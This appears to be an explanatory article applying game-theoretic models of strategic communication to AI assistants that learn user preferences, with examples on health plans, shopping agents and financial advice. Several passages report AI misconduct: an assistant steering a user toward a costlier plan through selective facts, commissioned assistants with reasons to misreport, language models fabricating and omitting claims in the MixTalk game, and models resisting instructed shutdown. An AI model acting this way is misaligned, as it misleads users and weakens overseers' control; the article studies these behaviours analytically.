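# Honesty and manipulation in assistants that learn preferences through dialogue: what strategic communication theory shows

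## Conversation between a user and an assistant as a game

Strategic communication theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies what people can learn from each other's messages when they may want different things. Economists developed it with lobbyists and legislators, sellers and buyers, or prosecutors and judges in mind. It also applies to a user asking an AI assistant for help. The assistant has to learn from the user what she wants, she relies on it for facts she doesn't have, and either may have reasons not to tell the whole truth.

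Choosing a health plan is a common example. Casolo (2026), in *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*, reported a survey by the insurance broker eHealth in which 48 per cent of more than 1,000 Americans had used an AI tool for this purpose. Suppose a 50-year-old woman in Dallas tells an assistant that she earns $80,000, needs both hips replaced and has no particular surgeon in mind. She wants to spend as little as possible over the year and asks which plan to buy. The assistant answers that she earns too much for a subsidy, and that Bronze plans, which have low premiums and high charges for treatment, are "usually a poor choice" before major surgery. She therefore asks it to find her a Gold plan.

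This exchange took place, except for the patient's stated wish to save money and her closing request. A health policy analyst had it with ChatGPT and described it in the 2026 article *Can AI help you shop for health insurance?* The analyst then looked up the cheapest plan at each level and added a year's premiums to the most the patient could have to pay for treatment, since she would reach that maximum on any plan with two hip replacements. The total was $17,864 for the Bronze plan and $18,866 for the Gold plan.

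The user reveals her preferences and the assistant reveals facts about the plans, and each can distort the other. She asked for Gold only because the assistant had led her to think it was cheaper. If she had seen the two totals, she would have asked for Bronze. But an assistant that learns from what users ask for would record a preference for generous cover. What a person asks for depends on her beliefs as well as her preferences, and here the assistant supplied the belief. The assistant also chooses its facts to suit what she has told it, so when she mentioned surgery, it brought up deductibles and left out premiums. An assistant that earned money on Gold plans could use this to lead her to ask for Gold and then fulfil the request, and anyone who read the conversation afterwards would see a user who got what she asked for.

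Information can be lost in both directions between user and assistant even when neither would gain by misleading the other. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and had most of them consult one of three older chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but in only 66 to 73 per cent when they conversed with participants. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Information was also lost between the chatbots' replies and the participants' final answers, which named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. Participants who used a chatbot did worse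 than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home.

### Senders, receivers and beliefs

In each flow, one party knows something and sends a message, and the other reads the message and acts. Economists call them the sender and the receiver, and the user and assistant take turns in these roles. When the user talks about herself, she is the sender, and her private information about herself, here mostly her preferences, is called her type. The assistant is the sender when it talks about the plans. It knows the state, which is the fact about the world that the best action depends on, such as which plan will cost her less. Each party has a payoff, a number that is higher when the outcome is better for that party. Because each payoff depends on what both parties do, the exchange is a game.

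The receiver starts with a prior, a probability for each possible state, and revises it by Bayes' rule when a message arrives:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) ÷ P(message)

The left side is the receiver's new belief. P(message) is the overall probability of that message, added up over all the states. P(message | state), the probability that the sender would send this message in that state, matters most for trust. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls the full list of these probabilities the sender's signalling policy and assumes that the receiver knows it. For example, a user who is recommended Gold can conclude that Gold is cheaper if the assistant recommends it only in that case, but learns nothing if the assistant recommends it to everyone.

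In a small example, a user chooses between a Bronze plan and a Gold plan. One of them will cost her less over the year, and the assistant knows which. She thinks it is Bronze with probability 0.6. The right plan is worth 1 to her (say, a thousand dollars saved) and the wrong one 0. Without advice, she buys Bronze and has an expected payoff of 0.6. The example compares two assistants. The aligned assistant has the same payoff as the user. The commissioned assistant earns 1 if she buys Gold and 0 otherwise, regardless of which plan is right for her.

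| State | If she buys Bronze | If she buys Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze costs less (probability 0.6) | User 1, aligned assistant 1, commissioned assistant 0 | User 0, aligned assistant 0, commissioned assistant 1 |
| Gold costs less (probability 0.4) | User 0, aligned assistant 0, commissioned assistant 0 | User 1, aligned assistant 1, commissioned assistant 1 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. For games with messages, economists use a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives three conditions for it. In every state, the sender sends only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver will respond. After every message, the receiver takes the best action given her belief. She forms that belief by Bayes' rule after any message that the sender actually uses.

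With the aligned assistant, an honest exchange meets all three. The assistant names the cheaper plan and the user buys it. When she hears "Gold", her belief that Gold is cheaper becomes (1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6) = 1. She gets the right plan every time, and her payoff rises from 0.6 to 1. A false report would lower the assistant's payoff as much as hers, so the assistant has no reason to make one. The honest exchange is therefore a fully revealing equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make the same point with a worker who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low, where each kind of worker enjoys the job that suits her. They add that the words are arbitrary, so the worker could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer understood the code.

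If the user believed the commissioned assistant's reports, it would say "Gold" when Bronze was cheaper and collect 1 instead of 0, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium. Suppose instead that it says "Gold" in both states, which economists call pooling. After hearing "Gold", her belief that Gold is cheaper is (1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.4, the same as before, and she buys Bronze. As long as she would also buy Bronze on hearing "Bronze", the assistant cannot do better by changing its message, so this is an equilibrium. No equilibrium exists in which this assistant's words change what she buys. This hurts both of them when Gold really is cheaper, which happens in four cases out of ten. She would save money and the assistant would earn its commission if she bought Gold, but the assistant cannot convince her to buy it.

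Messages can also vary and still carry no information. Suppose an assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to say "Gold" or "Bronze". After "Gold" the user's belief is (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), which is still 0.4, so she ignores the message. Since she ignores it, the assistant has no reason to say anything more useful. This is called a babbling equilibrium, and Babichenko and colleagues note that one always exists, even when the two parties' interests coincide. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in that case. They argue that people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for chatbots, which write in the user's own language. If a user has good reason to ignore a chatbot, it will usually be because of the chatbot's incentives, not because they haven't settled on what the messages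 mean.

### Three models of what a sender can do

The commissioned assistant failed to convince the user because nothing backed up its claims. The three main economic models of communication differ in what, if anything, backs up a speaker's claims.

*Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The sender learns the state and then picks a message. It can send any message in any state, and a lie carries no penalty beyond its effect on what the receiver does. The receiver makes no promises either, and does what looks best to her after each message. The Bronze and Gold example was cheap talk, and so is most ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982 that when the two parties' goals differ only somewhat, messages can stay truthful but become vaguer.

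In persuasion with commitment, also called Bayesian persuasion, the sender fixes its reporting rule before it learns the state and cannot depart from it afterwards, and the receiver knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) introduced the model. A company would come close to it if it published the exact rule its assistant uses to recommend plans and could not change that rule for a particular customer. Commitment makes messages believable, but the sender still chooses the rule to suit itself. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor who designs the investigation gets a fully rational judge to convict 60 per cent of defendants when only 30 per cent are guilty. Babichenko and colleagues consider the commitment assumption unreasonable in many settings, such as a broker's advice to an investor.

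In a disclosure game, the sender may withhold evidence but cannot forge it. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses a standard model in which a message is a set of states that must include the true one. An assistant could prove that Gold is cheaper when it is, or say only that one of the two plans is cheaper, but it could never prove something false. Silence is therefore informative, because a user who expects proof will wonder why she has not seen any. Under the right conditions, this suspicion forces the assistant to disclose everything.

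Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion into one model with two states and two actions, in which the sender always wants the same action, much like the commissioned assistant. They vary whether the sender can misreport what it knows or only conceal it, and the probability that the sender must follow the rule it announced rather than being free to revise it secretly after seeing the state. With no commitment, the model is cheap talk if the sender can misreport and disclosure if it can only conceal. With full commitment and freedom to misreport, it is Bayesian persuasion. The theory predicts that commitment leads senders to convey more information when they can lie, which helps the receiver, and less when they cannot, which hurts her.

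People in the laboratory moved in both of these directions. The theory also predicts that the two settings convey the same amount of information under full commitment, but senders who could not lie conveyed more. Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to senders who behaved as if their commitment did not exist. This is a practical reason to make lying difficult even when a sender has committed to a rule.

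Real exchanges often combine features of the models. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play MixTalk, a game set in insurance claims, recruitment and used-car listings. The receiver could check some of the sender's claims at a cost and had to take others on trust. Senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on how much the receiver could check.

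### The assistance game

Computer scientists developed a related model from inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using this technique to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to seek coffee for itself instead of for that person. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it less than she would by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are.

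Their answer was a game in which a human and a robot share one payoff, which depends on a parameter, θ, describing what the human wants. Both start from the same prior over θ, but only the human observes its value. In each round, both see the situation, act, receive the human's reward and see what the other did. Because they share the payoff, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, without either aim being written into the rules. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, treat the two names as equivalent, and the model is still in use, for instance in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026).

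The assistance game is closely linked to the economists' models. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, rewrite it as a signalling game, with the human as the sender and her expressed preferences as the message. As with the health plans, Bayes' rule implies that what the robot should conclude from her action depends on what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

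### What it means for an assistant to want something

An assistance game assumes that the assistant and the user have the same payoff. An assistant has a given payoff if its messages tend to bring about outcomes that score highly on it, whether or not the assistant has feelings or awareness. The payoff can come from the assistant's training, the company that operates it, or instructions.

Benavoli and colleagues describe a common training method in which a language model produces pairs of answers and people choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The language model's payoff is then predicted approval, which may not match what is good for the user. An operator can add its own aims through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that normally take precedence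 over the user's. In MixTalk, the senders' aims came entirely from instructions. Mahmud and colleagues told each sender which facts to convey accurately and which to inflate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took a narrower view of where conflict comes from. They wrote that human employees have desires of their own, whereas a machine's goals go wrong only because its designers do not know the correct goals and so cannot program them in. This is true of a designer who has the user's interests at heart, but it does not cover a broker who earns more when its chatbot sells Gold plans.

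A payoff also only approximates how a language model behaves. In MixTalk, the models that did best as senders often lagged as receivers, which would not happen with perfect players. Benavoli and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues instructed models to allow themselves to be shut down. Most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt, even though the system prompt officially takes precedence. An operator's instructions are therefore not enough to predict what an assistant will do.

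### Three questions about any assistant

How much the assistant helps the user depends on whose goals differ and how. In the example, the user lost nothing when the assistant had the same payoff as she did, and got no help when its goal was to sell Gold in every state. The operator also has goals, which may differ from the user's or the assistant's.

The game also depends on what the assistant can commit to or prove. The commissioned assistant could make claims but had no way to back them up. If it had had price sheets that it could not forge, it could have convinced the user when Gold really was cheaper.

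So far the user has known which assistant she faced. A naive user, who takes messages at face value, would buy Gold every time the commissioned assistant recommended it and be right with probability 0.4, compared with 0.6 if she had no advice. Many real users are somewhere between these two cases. Suppose the user thinks her assistant is equally likely to be aligned or commissioned. When Gold is cheaper, both kinds say "Gold", and when Bronze is cheaper, only the commissioned one does. When she hears "Gold", the probability that Gold is cheaper is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.57, so she buys it. Averaged over both kinds of assistant, she gets the right plan 70 per cent of the time, which is better than she would do with no advice. But she believes the commissioned assistant only because it might be an aligned one, and if her assistant is commissioned, she is right only 40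 per cent of the time.

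## What users tell an assistant that wants to help

A user who describes what she wants to an assistant that shares her payoff should have no reason to mislead it. Benavoli and colleagues prove this in their signalling-game version of the assistance game. The user's type consists of her utility function, which gives each option a number, and the random errors in her choices. Her message is a list of comparisons, such as a preference for one plan over another. The assistant uses this list to estimate her utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then considers a new option to replace what she would otherwise do, which it can carry out at once, drop, or ask her to approve.

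Suppose a user has a Bronze plan and the assistant is considering moving her to Gold. It thinks the move is worth 1 to her with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Moving her at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks her first and she makes no mistakes, she accepts only when the move is good, so asking has an expected value of 0.6. If she chooses wrongly a quarter of the time, asking is still worth 0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35. But with the same user, an assistant that is certain the move is good expects 1 from acting and only 0.75 from asking, so it does not ask. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an assistant has to keep track of its own uncertainty. In their 1,000 simulations, an assistant that used only its single best estimate of the user's utility never deferred to the user.

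In this game the user does best to send an honest message, because the assistant uses whatever it learns to serve her. Benavoli and colleagues mention one exception. A user who chooses with random error, and who knows in advance which way she will err, may do best to report the mistaken preference so that the assistant agrees with the choice she is about to make. They expect this exception to disappear when the user and assistant interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to later work.

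### Agreeing on what answers mean

The honesty result assumes that the assistant reads the user's answers as she means them. Suppose she cares either about low cost, with probability 0.6, or about a wide choice of doctors, with probability 0.4. She says "cost" or "doctors", the assistant picks a health plan, and both score 1 if the plan suits her and 0 if not. If she speaks plainly and the assistant takes her literally, they are in equilibrium and both score 1. They also score 1 in a second equilibrium, where she says "cost" when she wants a choice of doctors and "doctors" when she wants low cost, and the assistant interprets her answers accordingly. If she alone went back to plain speech, she would get the wrong plan every time. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which her answers carry no information. The assistant then always picks the cheap plan, and they score 0.6 on average. With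 ten types of user and ten messages, more than 3.6 million codes would work perfectly. But if the user and the assistant use different codes, they can do worse than if she had said nothing.

Farrell and Rabin argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of words, which is enough for an assistant to interpret most conversation. This helps less with signals that have no agreed meaning. A thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, polite, or short, and the assistant has to learn which from experience.

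In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how two parties can learn to cooperate by playing an assistance game many times. In each round, the human sees her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which the assistant observes. The human's preference may change between rounds, but nothing that happens in the game can affect how it changes.

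A policy for the human gives an action for every preference, and a policy for the assistant gives a response to every human action. Over T rounds, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define assistance regret as:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight) − (total reward the two actually earned)

Their algorithms work with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and keep regret to the order of T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Because T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, regret per round shrinks towards zero, and the average reward eventually reaches at least 63 per cent of what the best pair would have earned. If the human and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of the human's actions stand for policies for the assistant, they learn faster, and regret falls to the order of T^(1/2).

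The guarantee is only 63 per cent because the best pair of policies is hard to compute. With ten preferences, five human actions and ten possible responses, there are nearly a trillion pairs. Because the user has only five actions to signal with, the assistant can give at most five different responses, and the two must choose the five that suit as many preferences as possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share than 63 per cent unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems thought to be hard. The guarantee can be weak. In the example with cost and doctors, it is 0.63, while an assistant that ignored the user would get 0.6. The algorithms may do better than their guarantee.

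The theorem also makes demanding assumptions about the human. In every round, she must run an algorithm on all her past preferences to compute policies for both parties, then follow her own. She must also change policy rarely so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant has an easier task, since it runs a standard learning algorithm for each human action and needs to know only its possible responses and the rewards it receives. Real users do not behave as the theorem assumes, so it is better evidence that efficient cooperation is possible than that an assistant can learn from whatever its user does.

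The guarantee also fails if preferences can respond to the game's history. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues consider an adversary who picks each new preference after seeing that history. With three preferences and two signals, the adversary can hold the pair to a success rate of one half however long the game runs, while the best fixed code in hindsight would succeed at least two thirds of the time. A user's preferences can also change during a conversation, even though no adversary is choosing them, and the guarantee does not cover that.

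### The cost of a question

So far the assistant could ask any number of questions. In the Bronze and Gold example, asking a user who makes no mistakes raised the expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.6, so the assistant should ask only if answering reduces her payoff by less than 0.4. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, an assistant with no uncertainty never asks, even if the user's judgement is perfect. They advise users who want to keep control not to penalise the assistant for asking.

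An assistant can also save the user's time by guessing some of her preferences instead of asking about them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan model this choice in *When to Ask a Question*, with n yes-or-no preferences. Each user belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each of her preferences differs from her group's with probability p. The assistant knows these probabilities but not her group. It asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, getting B of them wrong. Her utility is n − k − B, so a question lowers it by as much as a wrong guess does.

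With ten preferences, p = 0.05 and two groups of equal size, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of the preferences right on average, for an expected utility of 5. Asking one question usually reveals the user's group and raises expected utility to about 8.1. If p were above one third, the answer would reveal too little about the user's other preferences to justify asking.

Now suppose that 90 per cent of users belong to one group. If the assistant asks nothing, it guesses that everyone has the majority's tastes. Majority users then get a utility of 9.5, minority users get 0.5, and the average is 8.6. Asking one question would give both groups about 8.1. The minority would do much better, but the average would fall, so an assistant that maximises average utility doesn't ask. Park and colleagues show that an assistant can systematically under-serve users with unusual preferences in this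 way. This can happen even when the assistant's aims don't conflict with those of its users taken together, because it maximises the average user's payoff rather than that of the person it is talking to.

The remedy depends on how much weight the designer gives to the worst-served users. In the model, increasing that weight can at first justify asking more questions, but eventually it justifies asking none, because each question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does, which cancels the benefit of asking. The pattern was simpler with real preferences. Park and colleagues used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked and the rest as disliked, and set the penalty for each question at 0.3. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. As they increased the weight on inequality, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all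 ten.

Developers can also train a model to ask better questions. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, start with a complete profile of a person's taste in films. A language model orders the facts from general to specific and writes a question that would reveal each one. The researchers then delete the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and pair each incomplete profile with the question that would restore the fact just deleted. They train a second model on these pairs. In use, this model starts with an empty profile and fills it in from general to specific, so it asks about genres before directors.

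After training, the model reconstructed profiles better. But Montazeralghaem and colleagues tested it on a simulated user, a language model that answered from the full profile or replied "I don't know" if the profile had no answer. This simulated user never tires of questions and has no reason to hide anything. Their method teaches a model which question to ask next, while Park and colleagues' model deals with when to stop asking.

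### Whether a question can be neutral

The wording of an assistant's question can also change the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game, then had them choose between pairs of short paths. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", a second "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" These questions can have different answers, just as buying a lottery ticket that wins is a poor decision with a good outcome.

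The question about outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards the path with the higher score. The question about decision-making shifted choices towards the path with fewer mistakes, but that could have been chance. In a second version of the game, with tunnels that sent the car to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider both the points already earned and where the car ended up, but the only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions.

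Only nine or ten people saw each wording, so we can't tell much from these experiments about how large such effects usually are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got clearer results in another experiment, with about 40 people in each group. When the screen showed either each path's score or a measure of its mistakes, people's choices shifted towards the paths favoured by whichever number they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the display and the wording probably changed how people turned their goals into choices, not the goals themselves.

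Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their control question, "Which path do you prefer?", as "chosen to reduce influence". It probably does, but it is not neutral, because each person answers by her own standard, which the assistant cannot see. In these experiments, people who saw the control question already tended to judge paths by the quality of the decisions.

An assistant doesn't need a neutral question if it knows how people with different preferences answer the one it asks. It can then use Bayes' rule to correct for the wording, just as it can for a reversed code. It goes wrong when it treats the answer to one question as the answer to another. The patient in Dallas might say yes if asked whether she wanted to avoid a high deductible, and also if asked whether she wanted to spend as little as possible over the year. The first answer points to Gold and the second to Bronze. Correcting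 for the wording is harder if the question itself changes what she believes, for example by suggesting that the deductible matters most.

People also adjust their answers based on how they expect the listener to use them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who knew their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

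### When the assistant serves a seller

A user has a stronger reason to adjust her answers if the assistant works for a shop. Suppose the shop sells two products, and she values the one she prefers at 2 and the other at 1.2. The assistant knows these values but not which product she prefers. It recommends one product and sets the price, and she buys if the price is no higher than her value for it.

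If she reveals her taste, the assistant recommends her preferred product and charges 2, so she gains nothing. If she stays silent, it has to recommend at random. A price of 2 would then sell half the time and earn 1 on average, while a price of 1.2 always sells, so it charges 1.2. Half the time she gets her preferred product and gains 0.8, so her expected gain is 0.4. The other half of the time she gets the product she values less, but the seller bears that loss, and she is better off staying silent.

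A vague hint would help her a little more. If the hint leads the assistant to her preferred product with probability δ, a price of 2 earns 2δ on average, so a price of 1.2 earns the seller at least as much as long as δ is no more than 0.6. At 0.6, her expected gain is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Any clearer hint would raise the price to 2. But she has to keep to the hint. If she expected a price of 1.2, she would rather name her favourite outright, and a seller who foresaw this would charge 2. She needs the kind of commitment that senders have in Bayesian persuasion, and a privacy setting fixed in advance can provide it.

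Ichihashi (2020), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, studies this choice with a consumer who decides how much to disclose before learning how much each product is worth to her. More disclosure brings better recommendations and higher prices. Ichihashi also considers a seller that promises not to use the information for pricing and fixes its prices in advance. In the example, the user would then have no reason to hold back, so she would reveal her taste. The seller would expect this and fix the price at 2. She would gain nothing, and the seller would earn 2 instead of 1.2. Ichihashi proves that the promise benefits the seller and hurts the consumer in a broader class of cases, and suggests that this may help explain why some car makers have adopted no-haggle prices. A user who hears that an assistant will never use her answers to set her price therefore also has reason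 to ask how the seller chose the price.

What a consumer can prove also matters. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, consider a consumer who can prove facts about her value for a single product, meaning the most she would pay for it. Her value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and without disclosure a monopolist charges 1/2. Suppose she can either prove her exact value or say nothing. Anyone who proves her value is charged exactly that amount, so everyone whose value is above the price for silent customers stays silent. That price therefore never falls below 1/2, and no consumer gains from being able to disclose.

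A consumer does better if she can prove a range for her value than if she must prove it exactly or not at all. Suppose she can prove that it lies between 1/2 and 1, or between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down. The seller's best price is the bottom of whichever range she proves, so everyone buys. The consumer's expected gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, the seller's revenue rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and no consumer is worse off. If sellers compete, all-or-nothing proof can be enough. A consumer who strongly prefers one seller's product can reveal her taste to the rival seller alone. The rival then cuts its price to win her over, which forces her favourite to charge less. In an example by Ali and colleagues, her favourite's price falls from 2 to 1.

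These strategies depend on the user controlling what the seller learns, which is hard in ordinary conversation. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) calls it "preference leakage" when a seller learns how much a consumer would pay even though neither side has explicitly disclosed it. One set of instructions for a shopping agent describes a person who wants headphones with strong noise cancellation and "a reliable premium product", and tells the agent not to state what the person can afford. A seller could still guess from the word "premium" that she would pay more than most. Users also have to know that their answers can affect prices. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023), an experimental study, concludes that teaching consumers how firms use their data and giving them control over it work best together, and that either one alone could harm them.

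A user often does not know whom her assistant serves. Suppose she believes with probability q that it is on her side, and that an assistant on her side would find her preferred product for 1.2 if it knew her taste. Revealing her taste gives her an expected gain of 0.8q, while staying silent gives her 0.4 with either kind of assistant. She should therefore reveal her taste only if q is above one half. If q is lower, she will stay silent even when the assistant is on her side, and it will recommend the wrong product half the time.

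## An unbiased AI financial adviser that does not know the investor's preferences

Asking a user what she wants works only if she knows. Someone with savings to invest may not know how much risk she can tolerate until an adviser asks how she would feel about losing a fifth of them. *Soft Information, Hard Decisions*, by Huang and Ouyang, models an AI adviser for such a person. The adviser has no conflict of interest and tries to recommend what suits her, but adviser and investor are both unsure what that is and may start from different guesses. Huang presented the work in June 2026 at a conference on AI and financial markets co-organised by SAIF, a Shanghai finance institute (SAIF, 2026).

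Automated advisers manage less than 2 per cent of the world's professionally managed assets, although they are cheap and, in this account, impartial. Huang and Ouyang attribute this to soft information, meaning traits that an investor finds hard to put into words, such as her attitude to risk. Their model doesn't rule out other explanations, such as a lack of trust.

### One number for two unknowns

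The investor is one of two types. In a concrete version of the model, an equity type should hold θ1 per cent of her savings in stocks, and a fixed-income type, who prefers the safety of bonds, should hold θ0 per cent. Both targets depend on market conditions, which the adviser knows and she does not. She thinks she is an equity type with probability p, and the adviser thinks so with probability p̂ ("p-hat"). If she holds a per cent in stocks, her expected payoff is:

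U = −p(a − θ1)² − (1 − p)(a − θ0)²

Her best choice is pθ1 + (1 − p)θ0, a blend of the two targets weighted by her belief. The adviser works out the same blend with its own belief and recommends:

m = p̂θ1 + (1 − p̂)θ0

Suppose p is 0.8, p̂ is 0.5 and the adviser recommends 50 per cent. The investor knows that the adviser has given too little weight to the equity target, but she doesn't know which two targets it blended. If they were 80 and 20 per cent, she wants 68 per cent. If they were 70 and 30, she wants 62. She can't work out both targets from a single recommendation, even if she knows exactly how the adviser's belief differs from hers.

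She can still make a good guess. If she knows that θ1 averages 75 and θ0 averages 25, and that both vary equally around those averages, she does best to add 15 points to whatever this adviser recommends. Some error remains, and Huang and Ouyang call the resulting loss the debiasing cost:

debiasing cost = (p − p̂)² ÷ (p̂² + (1 − p̂)²)

The formula measures the loss in units of each target's variance. The table gives this loss for p = 0.8, and the typical error in her holding if each target has a standard deviation of 10 points.

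| Adviser's belief p̂ | Debiasing cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 4.2 points |
| 0.6 | 0.077 | 2.8 points |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 2 points |

Without advice, the cost would be 0.68 and her typical error 8.2 points, so even the adviser at 0.5 roughly halves her error.

The advisers at 0.6 and 1 are equally far from her own belief, but she loses about half as much with the adviser at 1. That adviser is sure she is an equity type, so it recommends θ1 itself. She then knows θ1 exactly and has to guess only θ0, which has a weight of just 0.2 in her decision (0.04 when squared). The adviser at 0.6 recommends a mixture of the two targets, so she learns neither exactly.

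The debiasing cost exists only because the adviser gives a single number. If it recommended 80 per cent in stocks for growth and 20 per cent for safety, the investor could blend the two herself, and the cost would be zero whatever the adviser believed about her. A chatbot can easily answer like this. Huang and Ouyang's result is therefore a reason for an adviser that is unsure of its user's preferences to give conditional recommendations.

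### Why an opinionated adviser can be better

If an investor takes the recommendation immediately, an adviser that shares her belief serves her best. But if she first talks with the adviser, her belief will change, while an adviser with no memory of the conversation will keep the belief it started with. Huang and Ouyang show that the best starting belief for such an adviser is more extreme than hers. If she leans towards equity or fixed income, the adviser should lean further the same way, and it should be evenly divided only if she is.

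In a simple case, the investor starts with a belief of 0.8 that she is an equity type, and the conversation leaves her certain of her type. She learns that she is an equity type four times in five and a fixed-income type otherwise. The average debiasing cost is 0.5 for an adviser whose belief stays at 0.5, about 0.24 for one that stays at her starting belief of 0.8, and 0.2, the lowest possible, for one that stays at 1. The adviser at 1 gives perfect advice to equity types and useless advice to fixed-income types. The adviser at 0.8 gives good advice to equity types but almost useless advice to fixed-income types, because its recommendation contains so little of θ0.

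The advantage depends on the investor correcting for the adviser's opinion. A naive investor who simply followed the recommendation would have a typical error of 23 points with the adviser at 1 and 21 points with the adviser at 0.8, so the opinionated adviser is worse for her. To make the correction, an investor also has to know how opinionated the adviser is. In the model she knows this, but a chatbot's user would have to guess.

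### Learning by talking

In the dialogue stage, the investor and the adviser both receive a stream of noisy evidence about her type. Over a short time dt, the evidence changes by:

ds = ω dt + σ dB

Here ω is 1 if she is an equity type and 0 if she is a fixed-income type, dB is random noise, and σ is the amount of noise. The evidence therefore drifts upwards for an equity type and has no trend for a fixed-income type. Huang and Ouyang call 1/σ the prompt quality. When she describes herself clearly, the noise is small and any trend soon shows.

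Her belief changes by p(1 − p)/σ times a random shock, so it moves almost three times as much when p is 0.5 as when it is 0.9. Talking also costs her c per unit of time, and at a random moment she may run out of patience and take whatever the adviser recommends. She therefore does best to keep talking while her belief lies between a lower and an upper threshold and to ask for the recommendation when it reaches either one. In between, the value of her position, V(p), satisfies:

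0 = −c + λ(g(p) − V(p)) + p²(1 − p)² ÷ (2σ²) × V″(p)

The first term is the loss from delay. The second is the loss if she runs out of patience, which happens at rate λ and leaves her with g(p), the value of taking the recommendation now. The last is the benefit of learning more.

The value g(p) consists of two losses. The first is the debiasing cost, and the second is p(1 − p)(Δ² + 2), where Δ is the gap between the average targets in standard deviations. The second loss arises because the investor doesn't know her own type, and it would remain even if the adviser told her both targets. In the running example, Δ is 5, so this loss is 0.16 × 27 = 4.32, which is 24 times the highest debiasing cost in the table. Unless the targets are close together, she gains much more from finding out what she wants than from having an adviser that agrees with her.

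People differ in how well they can explain their needs to an adviser. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had a representative sample of people (1,000, according to MIT Sloan) write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, and gave the prompts to GPT-5.2. Following the advice would have brought their choices more in line with economic theory, with larger savings buffers and wider use of diversified stock funds. But the recommendations varied systematically with gender, financial literacy and experience of AI. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in what people want. If the rest comes from how they write, some groups get advice that fits them less well.

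### When memory hurts

Huang and Ouyang represent memory as the probability κ that the adviser absorbs each piece of evidence. Its belief then follows hers according to:

ln(p̂ ÷ (1 − p̂)) − ln(p̂₀ ÷ (1 − p̂₀)) = κ × [ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) − ln(p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))]

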